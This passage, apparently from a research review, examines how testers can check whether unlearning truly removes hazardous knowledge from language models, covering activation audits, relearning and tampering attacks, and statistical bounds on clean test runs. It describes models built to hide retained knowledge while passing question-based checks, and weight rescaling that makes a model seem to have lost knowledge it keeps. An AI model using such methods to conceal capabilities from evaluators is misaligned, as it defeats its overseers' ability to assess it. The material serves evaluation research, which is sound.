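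Models that Yang and Yeung built to hide intact knowledge passed every question-based check in 12 of 45 cases. They therefore recommend the screen only for models produced by ordinary unlearning methods, and they argue that for any finite set of questions, some possible model could pass while still hiding knowledge. A developer checking its own work might accept that restriction, but a regulator, or anyone else who has to consider that a developer may have tuned a model to pass, could not.

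The screen would also be hard to apply to a real hazardous capability. It needs a base model from before the unwanted learning, but a large model usually learns virology from the same text as everything else. It also needs never-learned facts that match the forgotten ones in kind and difficulty, which are easy to produce when all the facts are invented but much harder for a real science.

### When retained facts imply the forgotten one

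The comparison with never-learned facts assumes that a model trained without a fact would lack that knowledge. This is false when the model can infer the fact from others it learned. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels. Unlearning may remove the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but leave the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley, from which the model can infer that they are siblings.

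Suppose a candidate's loss is 4 nats on a forgotten fact and 8 on never-learned facts. If nothing in the retain set bears on the forgotten fact, a reference model's loss on it would also be about 8, and the candidate still contains information that should have been removed. If retained facts imply the forgotten fact, a reference model's loss might be 1, and unlearning has removed more than retraining would have. The tester's measurements are the same in both cases, so no rule based on them can classify both correctly.

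Yang and Yeung's identifiability theorem makes this general. Let *X* stand for everything the tester can measure without a reference model, and let τ* be the reference model's loss on the forgotten facts, which is the right threshold for adequate forgetting. Under the theorem's assumptions, a rule that always chooses an adequate candidate from *X* exists if and only if

$$\tau^{*}=g(X)\quad\text{for some function } g$$

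The measurements have to determine the threshold. They do for isolated invented facts, because the never-learned facts show how the model responds when it doesn't know something, but not when the same measurements could come from either an isolated fact or an implied one. Yang and Yeung acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. One is that the tester's measurements identify a candidate close to the reference among those that have forgotten enough.

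TOFU, the collection of questions about invented authors, is outside this limit because its answers follow a predictable style, so a model trained on the other authors can partly guess them. The reference model's loss on the forgotten answers was between about 0.5 and 2 nats, compared with about 8 on never-learned questions. The screen rejected all 16 candidates with each of three random seeds, and no amount of reasonable forgetting would have been enough to pass it.

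A tester can sometimes detect this problem in advance. Yang and Yeung gave the base model the supporting evidence in its prompt and measured its loss on the fact. They subtracted the loss of the model that had learned the fact in training. The difference is large for an isolated fact and close to zero for one that the evidence implies. In a controlled experiment, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true effect of leaving a fact out of training. But the tester has to know which evidence to supply. The researchers had written the evidence for the invented facts, whereas nobody has a list of everything that bears on a step in a laboratory procedure.

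Matching a reference model may be the wrong goal for a hazardous capability, because the reference might be able to rebuild the capability from harmless knowledge. The developer would then have to remove some of that harmless knowledge too.

Wang and colleagues tested how much this damages the model's other knowledge. They chose 100 facts about the Harry Potter characters, searched for chains of other facts that implied each one, and compared three forget sets. The first contained only the target facts, the second added every supporting fact they had found, and the third added a smaller selection of supporting facts, chosen to break every chain they had found with the least damage to other knowledge. The table gives results for Gemma4-31B with a version of the NPO method that also trains on the retain set. A score of 1 in the middle column means that unlearning completely broke the chains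 used in the evaluation.

| Forget set | How far the chains were broken | Answers to nearby questions that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Targets and the smaller selection | 0.583 | 84.4% |

Removing all the support nearly eliminated the inference, but it also removed most of what the model knew nearby. Removing the smaller selection is a compromise, and it worked better on Qwen3.5-27B, where it scored 0.883 and left 89.1 percent of nearby answers unchanged. But it can only break the chains that the search finds, and family relationships in a novel are far simpler than the connections within a science.

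### Reading the activations

Brennan and colleagues looked for tumour DNA in surgical margins that seemed clear under the microscope. Researchers with access to a model's weights can similarly check its activations for unlearned knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compared activations before and after unlearning. Let *Y* record whether a piece of text belongs to the forget set, and let *B* and *U* be the activations that the original and unlearned models compute for it. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *B*) measures, in bits, how much *B* reveals about *Y*. It cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no label. Goel and colleagues split it into two parts:

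$$I(Y;B)=\underbrace{I_{\text{unique to }B}}_{\text{unlearned knowledge}}+\underbrace{I_{\text{shared by }B\text{ and }U}}_{\text{residual knowledge}}$$

Unlearned knowledge is information that only the original model's activations contain. Residual knowledge is information that the activations of both the original and unlearned models contain. To estimate residual knowledge, the researchers trained a linear probe on each model's activations to predict *Y*, while pushing the two probes to agree.

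The table shows their results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO. The last column adds the two estimates.

| Method | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| GradDiff | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
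| Retraining without the forget set | not given | 0.002 | |

The near-zero figure for the retrained model suggests that the probes detect what training on the forget set left behind, not just differences between the texts. The audit also has some predictive value. Models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to two attacks that try to reverse unlearning, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71. The correlations were lower, between 0.24 and 0.51, for Min-K%++, a standard test for whether a model has trained on a given text.

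By the equation above, each row's sum should equal *I*(*Y*; *B*), which depends only on the original model, so the sums should all be the same. Instead they range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, and the figures for the other two model families vary similarly. The ranking of methods may well be right, but the estimates evidently contain errors of a few tenths of a bit, more than the whole residue reported for RMU.

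Goel and colleagues note that their estimate is a lower bound, so a high value is good evidence that something remains. A low value may only mean that a linear probe on the final layer could not detect it. The audit is therefore also a screening test, and they state that it offers no certified guarantee.

It also measures whether the activations reveal that a text was in the forget set, which is different from whether the model knows what the text says. On TOFU the two are closely related, since the forgotten and retained authors are similar. If the forget set were virology papers and the retain set were Wikipedia, almost any competent model would represent the two sets differently because their topics differ, so even a reference model would seem to have residual knowledge.

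The results also depend on how the tester reads the activations. Li and colleagues' simple classifiers had found almost nothing in models altered with RMU. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained a copy of the model's output layer to produce answers from the activations at each layer, using 80 percent of the forget questions for training and the rest for testing. On WMDP biology, this recovered more from a model altered with RMU than from models altered with NPO or SimNPO, although the RMU model scored lowest of the three on the multiple-choice questions. Their main comparisons use the original model rather than a reference, so some of the recovered content may be legitimate biology, or guesses based on what the trained copy learned from the training questions.

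Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoid training a reader. They take the unlearned model's activations at one layer, insert them into the original model at the same place, and let the original finish the computation. If the original still predicts the forgotten answer, the inserted activations must have contained enough to lead to it. The researchers then repeat this with activations from a reference model. If the original's prediction gets worse by Δ<sub>U</sub> with the unlearned model's activations and by Δ<sub>R</sub> with the reference's, the share erased at that layer is

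$$\text{erased}=\frac{\Delta_U}{\Delta_R}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 set to those limits. The final score is a weighted average over layers. In one example, a model trained to reply "I don't know" had forgotten the phrase "historical fiction". A simpler method, which reads each layer directly through the model's own output layer, gave an erasure score of 0.801. Patching gave 0.209, so most of the knowledge was still there in a form the direct reading could not interpret.

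Lee and colleagues compared 20 measures of unlearning on TOFU. Their own measure best separated models that had trained on the forget set from models that had not, ranking such a pair correctly 97 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the best measure based on outputs alone. The difference is modest, but the output-based measures were generally much less stable when the researchers trained the models a little further.

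*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) used a related approach on image classifiers altered with 12 unlearning methods. Restoring selected internal features from the original model often brought the forgotten class back, so the later layers could still use those features. This does not show that the altered model still held them, because they came from the original model.

All these methods work best with a reference model. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) note that training one for a large language model is prohibitively expensive, and conclude that there is "no true oracle" for what a model knows. They found that gradient ascent could reduce a Llama model's overlap with the forgotten answers to zero while barely changing the geometry of its activations. Their own measure needs no reference model, but how it related to recoverability depended on the attack.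 More scattered activations were associated with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt, but with more recovery when the attacker altered the activations directly.

When Lee and colleagues computed their score without a reference, the ranking of 150 unlearned models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.994), but the score no longer showed where a model fell between intact and erased. A developer without a reference could therefore tell which of two models had forgotten more, but couldn't tell whether either had forgotten enough.

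## Does further training bring the capability back?

In a relearning test, the tester trains an unlearned model a little further and measures how fast the lost capability returns. If the model regains the capability faster than a model that never had it could learn it, unlearning probably left much of the capability in the weights.

Let *A*<sub>U</sub>(*t*) be the unlearned model's score after *t* steps of further training, and *A*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) the score of a reference model after the same training. The evidence for residue is the difference:

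$$E(t)=A_U(t)-A_R(t)$$

A large difference early in training suggests that knowledge survived. With enough training, both models will learn the material, and *E* will shrink to zero whether or not any knowledge survived. The tester therefore has to train long enough to undo suppression but stop before the reference model learns the material too.

This test does not require finding the edge of the capability. The difficulty, as with the earlier tests, is the lack of a reference model.

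### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did without the missing reference by choosing facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Since the retraining facts do not reveal the test facts, any correct answers beyond lucky guesses must come from knowledge already in the model's weights.

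They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. They kept only settings that cost the model at most 5 percent of its accuracy on the retain set. The retraining used 628 facts and up to six passes through them, and each test used 157 facts. They measured success by the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's test accuracy after retraining}}{\text{original model's test accuracy after the same retraining}}$$

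For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. This overstates the recovery somewhat, because guessing alone would score 25 percent. If the original model scored 70 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 62 percent, which is 81 percent of the way from guessing to the original score. By either measure, most of the knowledge had survived.

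Deeb and Roger also checked the test itself with invented birthdays. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent on the test portion after retraining, so the retraining facts provided little information about the test facts.

For the opposite check, Deeb and Roger built a model that was certain to contain hidden knowledge. They taught it birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them while changing only the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forgotten birthdays from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining raised it to 83 percent, about the same as for the birthdays the model was meant to keep. The experiment is a rare direct check of a test's sensitivity, though it covers only one way of hiding facts. Deeb and Roger expect the test could fail if each fact were hidden in a different place, because uncovering some facts would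 then not uncover the others.

Birthdays taught by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, were also easier to unlearn than facts from the original training. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, close to what guessing would produce. Deeb and Roger warn that experiments on freshly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is. This warning applies to TOFU and to Yang and Yeung's testbed, because both use invented facts taught shortly before unlearning.

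The method does not extend easily to skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, which nobody can divide into parts that reveal nothing about each other. Even WMDP needed pruning, because some of its questions test skills or draw on the same information. A hazardous capability that is mostly laboratory skill would be hard to test this way.

### Sixteen steps of training

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared retraining with other ways of recovering unlearned knowledge from a model. The researchers used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried eleven attacks on the resulting models. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six altered the model's activations or weights. None of the retraining attacks used more than 16 steps or 128 examples.

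The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions that each model answered correctly, before any attack and after the most successful attack of each kind. Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, pushes the activations for forget text away from their original directions.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
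| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 |

After circuit breaking, the best prompt attack raised the score by only 2 points, so a tester who used prompts alone would have found almost nothing. Altering the model raised it by 40 points. Retraining was especially effective, and a single step added more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR was the most resistant method, but its model's writing was often not fluent, which makes that resistance less impressive.

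Che and colleagues had no reference model, and some of their retraining text came from the forget set, so the retraining may have taught the models a few answers. But 128 examples probably could not have taught them most of the answers to a test with 1,273 questions. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives further evidence that such recovery is mostly not new learning. It tested methods like RMU and found that attacks aimed at biology could also bring back cybersecurity knowledge, which biology texts are unlikely to teach.

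The relearning test may also be useful for models whose weights stay private. In 64 of Che and colleagues' 65 models, the better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much capability as the best prompt attack. In 60 models, it also recovered at least as much as prompt attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute had not disclosed to the rest of the team. A developer could use retraining as a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks might extract, although all 65 models were versions of the same Llama model.

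### Recovery from training on harmless data

Retraining on data unrelated to the forget set is a cleaner test, because the data cannot teach the forgotten material. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch, which gave them a true reference model. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes.

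The choice of unusual pictures matters because a classifier will usually recognise a typical picture of an aeroplane even if it was never trained on that picture. A correct answer would therefore not show that the model had retained information about it. The reference model recognised only about half of the unusual pictures.

Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forget set to about the same level. When the researchers then trained the models further on the retain set alone, accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100 percent for some methods, while the reference model stayed at about 50 percent. This further training included none of the forgotten pictures, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. The effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers used new pictures instead of the retain set, which suggests that retraining on data a model has already seen is better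 at restoring what it learned alongside that data.

The size of the change in the weights predicted which models would resist relearning, and methods that moved the weights only a short distance from the original were the easiest to reverse. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore pushed the weights further away, for example by adding random noise and then repairing the model with the retain set. This made the models much more resistant, but the most resistant ones were also the least accurate on ordinary test pictures.

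It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, which have many more capabilities that such damage could harm. *Erased, but Not Gone* does report a related result in language models, where the internal differences between unlearned and retrained models made forgotten information return faster.

### Models that never saw the hazardous text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, nearly provided the reference model missing for WMDP. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first filtered out documents containing terms associated with hazardous biology. Their strong filter removed about 8 percent of the documents from the main stage of training.

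The scores before retraining help explain the WMDP results for RMU. The unfiltered model answered 52.8 percent of the biology questions correctly, and the strongly filtered model answered 39.9 percent. A model with very little exposure to the material can therefore score far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, partly because the answer options give clues. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, and three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly without seeing the question text.

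The models that Li and colleagues altered with RMU scored between 31 and 34 percent. The comparison is rough because they were different models, but RMU may have pushed scores below what real ignorance would produce. Perhaps it disrupts the processing of hazardous text so badly that the model can't use the clues. On the 868 questions without this weakness, the strongly filtered model scored 34.7 percent and the unfiltered one 43.2 percent.

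O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on WMDP's collection of biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the question writers had worked from the same papers. The filtered models resisted the training for more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. When the researchers retrained the models on Wikipedia text instead, the filtered models' biology scores did not change, whereas circuit breaking applied to an unfiltered model soon stopped working.

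A relearning test should come out this way if the knowledge is truly absent. But the filtered models are not necessarily safe. They could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, and none of the models withstood retraining combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues also describe 10,000 steps as not very many in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. The researchers think finding good training data may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing.

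### Methods reported to resist

Several papers from 2026 report unlearning that survives retraining, but the budgets are mostly small.

*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) tested a method called TRU on WMDP biology by retraining with one pass through 15 examples or three passes through 5. The unlearning score fell slightly, from 7.01 to 6.56 at worst. Che and colleagues allowed much more retraining, with 128 examples.

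*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested further training on up to 60 examples with Zephyr-7B. When the model had been treated with ordinary NPO, this training raised its WMDP biology score to 63 percent. When the researchers added their own protection, BECON, the score reached only 36 percent. The difference is large, but 60 examples is still a small test.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) has a stronger control, a reference model trained only on the retain set. The paper retrained models on a tenth of the forget set and compared them with this reference throughout. One version of NPO stayed close to the reference the whole time, as a developer would want. The retraining data was only 1 percent of the full dataset, so a longer test might reveal a difference.

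*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's division into retraining and test facts. It argues that earlier methods are weak because they make changes along the main directions of a model's activations, and retraining easily reverses those changes. Its method, MCU, also makes changes along minor directions, which largely survived retraining.

Results like these depend heavily on how the tester retrains the model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested existing methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at five learning rates, which set how much each step changes the weights. The table gives the number of steps and the final WMDP biology score at the lowest rate, where 510 steps was apparently the limit. At the four higher rates, the models' final scores were between 57 and 67 percent.

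| Method | Score before retraining | Lowest learning rate | Steps at the four higher rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20% | 120 steps, 61% | 20 to 33 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 300 steps, 60% | 23 to 33 |
| RMU | 26% | 510 steps, 56% | 23 to 40 |
| NPO | 28% | 510 steps, 51% | 40 to 66 |
| GradDiff | 23% | 510 steps, 44% | 50 to 223 |
| TAR | 29% | 510 steps, 31% | 66 to 126 |

A tester who tried only the lowest rate would have found TAR almost completely resistant, but at each of the higher rates the protection was gone within about 130 steps. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, had reported that its safeguards survived thousands of steps.

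In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), some retraining settings recovered almost nothing from any model, and another ruined every model's general abilities. The paper concludes that a setting which fails against every unlearning method shows nothing about how well any of them resists retraining. A tester should therefore run each setting on a model known to contain suppressed knowledge, as Deeb and Roger did, before accepting that an unlearned model has passed.

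### Slow relearning does not prove removal

A developer can slow down retraining without removing any knowledge. Under idealised assumptions, the number of steps *k* that an efficient training method needs is roughly

$$k \approx D\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\varepsilon}}$$

where *D* is the distance from the current weights to weights that have the capability, ε is the error the trainer will accept, and *L* measures how sharply the slope of the error can change as the weights change. Removing knowledge should increase *D*, which fits Siddiqui and colleagues' finding about distance. Increasing *L* also slows training, because it forces the trainer to take smaller steps.

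Rosati and colleagues use this to build SpecDef, which changes a model's weights so that *L* becomes very large while the model's answers stay the same. The model keeps all its knowledge but is slow to retrain. They also prove that someone who understands the protection can undo it by making the model somewhat larger, and that this weakness affects a broad class of similar methods.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to the Deep Ignorance models. They rescaled some of the weights in a way that changed how fast the model learned but none of its answers. Then they retrained the models for 293 steps on some WMDP biology questions and tested them on others, with three runs of each.

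| Model | Accuracy on retraining questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once scaling is taken into account. The held-out results, which better measure what the models already knew, do not fully support this conclusion. Rescaling the filtered model narrowed its gap with the unfiltered one from about 15 points to 6, and with only three runs, the remaining gap could be due to chance. The experiment also ran for far fewer steps than the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*.

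The second row is the more serious problem for the relearning test. That model was trained on all the hazardous text but scored slightly lower on the held-out questions than the model trained on almost none of it, so a tester comparing the two would have passed the second-row model.

The same paper gives a small mathematical example of how this can happen. Imagine a model that consists of a single number, θ, starting at 0. One training example teaches it a secret, *Y*, which is either +1 or −1, and every later example teaches it the value 0. If each step moves θ a fraction η of the way towards the example, then after *n* later steps

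$$\theta=\eta(1-\eta)^n\,Y$$

With η = 0.1 and 50 later steps, θ is about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The model's output is almost exactly what it would be if it had never seen the secret. Retraining it on *Y* with steps of the same size until the error, ½(θ − *Y*)², falls to 0.01 takes 19 steps, the same number as for a model starting at 0. But anyone who looks at the sign of θ can read off the secret.

Real models are much more complicated, and nobody has shown that unlearning leaves knowledge in such a neat form. But the example shows that slow relearning doesn't prove the information is gone.

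### Fast relearning does not prove residue

Further training can also quickly give a capability to a model that never had it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models that learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from ordinary writing. It reports that, with further training, models trained without viral proteins soon caught up with models trained on unfiltered data. The smallest models had caught up by the first check. Larger models needed more training, and their performance on other proteins got somewhat worse in the process.

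Training on non-viral data alone also improved the filtered models' predictions about viral proteins. The models had presumably learned general patterns that apply to both viral and non-viral proteins. Filtering may work better for the knowledge studied in *Deep Ignorance* because specific experimental findings are harder to infer from general patterns.

Without a reference model, a tester would probably have mistaken the protein models' fast recovery for residue. The difference between reviving old knowledge and learning something new matters when judging an unlearning method. It matters less when deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because a dangerous capability that anyone can add with a little training is a risk either way. A developer planning a release needs to know how much training it takes in total to acquire the capability, so *A*<sub>U</sub>(*t*) is more important than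 *E*(*t*) for that decision.

### Retraining compared with following patients

Relearning tests are the nearest equivalent to watching for recurrence after surgery. Both detect whatever was left behind when it returns, so neither depends on sampling the right spot. Doctors needed decades of follow-up, but a tester can get results from a model in hours or days. The tester can also retrain many copies of the same model in different ways, while a doctor can follow a patient only once.

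Recurrence is the outcome doctors want to prevent, while a relearning test only imitates what people might do after a model's release. Those people will choose their own data, methods and budgets, and they can keep trying after a failure. They can also choose methods that the tests left out, whereas tumours vary without responding to gaps in a follow-up study. Past relearning results would therefore go out of date as training methods improved, in a way that recurrence rates after an unchanged operation would not. The developer can repeat the tests with each new method, but the model may already be public by then.

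## How many clean answers would support a claim of removal?

Testers can run only a finite number of tests, whether they question an unlearned model directly or retrain it first. Even if every result is clean, the model may still give a hazardous answer to the next request. But testers can use the number of clean results to put a limit on how often that could happen.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the model fails, by giving a hazardous answer, on a request chosen at random. If the requests are independent, the probability that all *n* answers are clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the failure rate at which a completely clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

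$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the 3/*n* formula comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the formula to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death or complication.

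The table gives the limit for three numbers of clean answers. The largest is the number of questions in RippleBench, a benchmark of topics near the unlearned ones.

| Clean answers | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | about 99,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 10,000 |
| 352,961 | 0.00085% | about 85 |

The same formula covers retraining. If a tester retrains 20 copies of a model, each in a randomly chosen way, and none regains the capability, up to 14 percent of such attempts might still restore it.

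These limits are the highest rates compatible with the results. The true rate may well be zero, but the results cannot show that it is. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives a lower limit of zero when a sample contains no harmful output. The upper limit shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero.

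A tester can combine the number of clean answers with prior knowledge about the model. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such knowledge is especially valuable when nobody has seen a failure, because starting assumptions meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. For the same run of *n* clean answers, two common assumptions give upper limits on the failure rate of about 3/*n* and 1.9/*n*. For unlearning, the useful prior knowledge would be how well it worked on earlier models. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, most of what the models had learned in their original training survived unlearning.

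### How far a clean run should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a model, a higher failure rate *p*<sub>u</sub> and a lower one *p*<sub>s</sub>. A clean run multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}$$

AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model answers all of them cleanly, and the two rates being compared are 1 percent and 0.5 percent. Someone who had thought the rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 7 percent. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the probability falls only from 50 to about 44 percent. Reducing the odds of the higher rate tenfold takes 458 clean answers in the first case and about 4,600 in the second.

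Kaur concludes from an audit of eight test collections that current benchmarks are large enough to test for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The number of answers needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, and rescoring the same answers adds no evidence.

Kaur finds that, at a failure rate of 1 percent, a clean run of 520 questions provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Both results still favour the lower rate, because a 1 percent rate would produce about five failures in 520 questions. But one reproducible failure refutes a developer's claim that a capability is completely gone, however many clean answers came before it.

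### When the test misses failures

The rule of three takes for granted that the tester notices every failure. Suppose the test detects only a share *s* of them, perhaps because the grader, often another language model, doesn't recognise some hazardous answers. The tester then sees failures at a rate of *ps*, and the limit becomes

$$p_{\max}=\frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{s}\approx\frac{3}{ns}$$

With a sensitivity of 44 percent, the figure for bread-loafing small facial carcinomas, 3,000 clean answers put an upper limit of 0.23 percent on the failure rate, instead of 0.10 percent. A tester can make up for a low *s* by asking more questions, but has to know *s* to calculate the limit.

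This correction also supposes that the misses happen independently, one question at a time. Often a whole type of test misses the knowledge. After DPO, for example, Chen and colleagues' model failed every plain question about the Enron records but still answered some that followed solved examples. Asking more plain questions would not have helped. If *s* is instead the probability that the chosen type of question can bring out the knowledge at all, and *p* is the failure rate when it can, then

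$$P(\text{all clean, knowledge present})=(1-s)+s(1-p)^n\;\geq\;1-s$$

At *s* = 0.8, surviving knowledge escapes at least a fifth of the time, even with a million questions.

It may therefore take less work to strengthen the test than to ask more questions. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. A single clean result from it cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary questions if unsafe models failed 0.1 percent of the time and safe ones 0.05 percent. A procedure that succeeds against 90 percent of both kinds of model provides no evidence.

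### Multiple-choice questions

Because guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, the tester has to look for a score above chance. If the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}=\frac14+\frac34k$$

Suppose a model scores exactly 25 percent on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. Sampling error is about 2.4 percentage points either way, so its expected score could be as high as 27.4 percent. It might then know about 3 percent of the answers, or 40 questions. For *n* questions, the largest share consistent with a chance score is roughly

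$$k_{\max}\approx\frac{1.96\sqrt{\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac34\,/\,n}}{3/4}\approx\frac{1.13}{\sqrt n}$$

If the model had written 1,273 answers in its own words and all were clean, the limit would be 0.24 percent. A tester would need about 230,000 multiple-choice questions to reach the same limit, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions.

Uncertainty about how well a model can guess can matter more than sampling error. The strongly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored well above the 25 percent expected by chance on these questions, so a score at chance may mean that unlearning has damaged a model's ability to answer them.

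In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 128 answers per multiple-choice question from a Zephyr-7B model altered with NPO, and its score stayed at 26 percent, about chance. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90 percent of the time. Without any options, it wrote gibberish. The score showed that the model could no longer take the test, but it is weak evidence about what the model's weights held.

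### Where the questions come from

The rule of three applies to requests like the ones tested, so its limit does not apply to real use if the test questions don't resemble it. Even a large test may include few questions about the hazardous part. If 30 of 3,000 clean answers are about laboratory procedures, the limit is 0.1 percent for all requests but 9.5 percent for requests about laboratory procedures.

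The questions also have to be independent. RippleBench has about five questions for each Wikipedia article, and a model that has lost the content of an article will probably miss all five. If *m* questions share each article and ρ is the correlation between their results, the test is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With ρ = 1, the 352,961 questions count as about 70,600, and the number of failures that a clean run would allow in 10 million requests rises from 85 to about 420. If results were also identical for all the articles around each of the 584 starting topics, the number would be about 51,000. The right figure presumably lies somewhere between these extremes, but finding it would require measuring the correlations.

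Finally, the limit applies to random requests, and attackers do not choose theirs at random. At the limit for 352,961 clean answers, the model fails on about one request in 118,000, so someone sending random requests would need about that many attempts on average. An attacker can keep the wordings that come closest to working, vary them and try again, which usually takes far fewer attempts. Once a wording works, the attacker can publish it, and others can use it without having to search.

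### Low rates and full coverage

The 3/*n* limit does not depend on how varied the requests are. A random sample of 3,000 gives the same limit whether people ask a model about one subject or a thousand. But the failures within that limit could all lie in one rare kind of request, and a developer who wants to rule that out has to test every kind.

The number of kinds grows very quickly with the number of ways in which requests can differ. A cut surface has two dimensions. If a pathologist divides each into five parts, the surface has 25 cells, and one sample from each is a manageable amount of work. Suppose requests vary along 10 dimensions, such as subject, language, length and level of detail, and a tester divides each into five parts:

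$$5^2=25,\qquad 5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625,\qquad 5^{20}\approx 10^{14}$$

RippleBench has enough questions to put one in at most 3.6 percent of the cells in 10 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, a tester asking 1,000 questions a second would need about 3,000 years to cover every cell.

A regular grid has the same trouble with small patches of residue. If a patch is half as wide as the spacing between bread-loaf slices, a slice will hit it half the time. In 10 dimensions, if a patch is half as wide as the grid spacing in every direction, a grid of single questions would hit it about once in 1,000 times.

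This is an illustration and not a measurement of any model. Nobody knows how many dimensions matter for surviving knowledge, and many of the cells may contain requests that no one would make. A model's behaviour in one cell may also help predict its behaviour in the next, just as a tumour-free slice gives information about the tissue beyond it. A tester who could show that a model is this regular would need far fewer questions, but Angell and colleagues' results on rewording, described below, suggest that models are not always so regular.

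### A test that no model could fail

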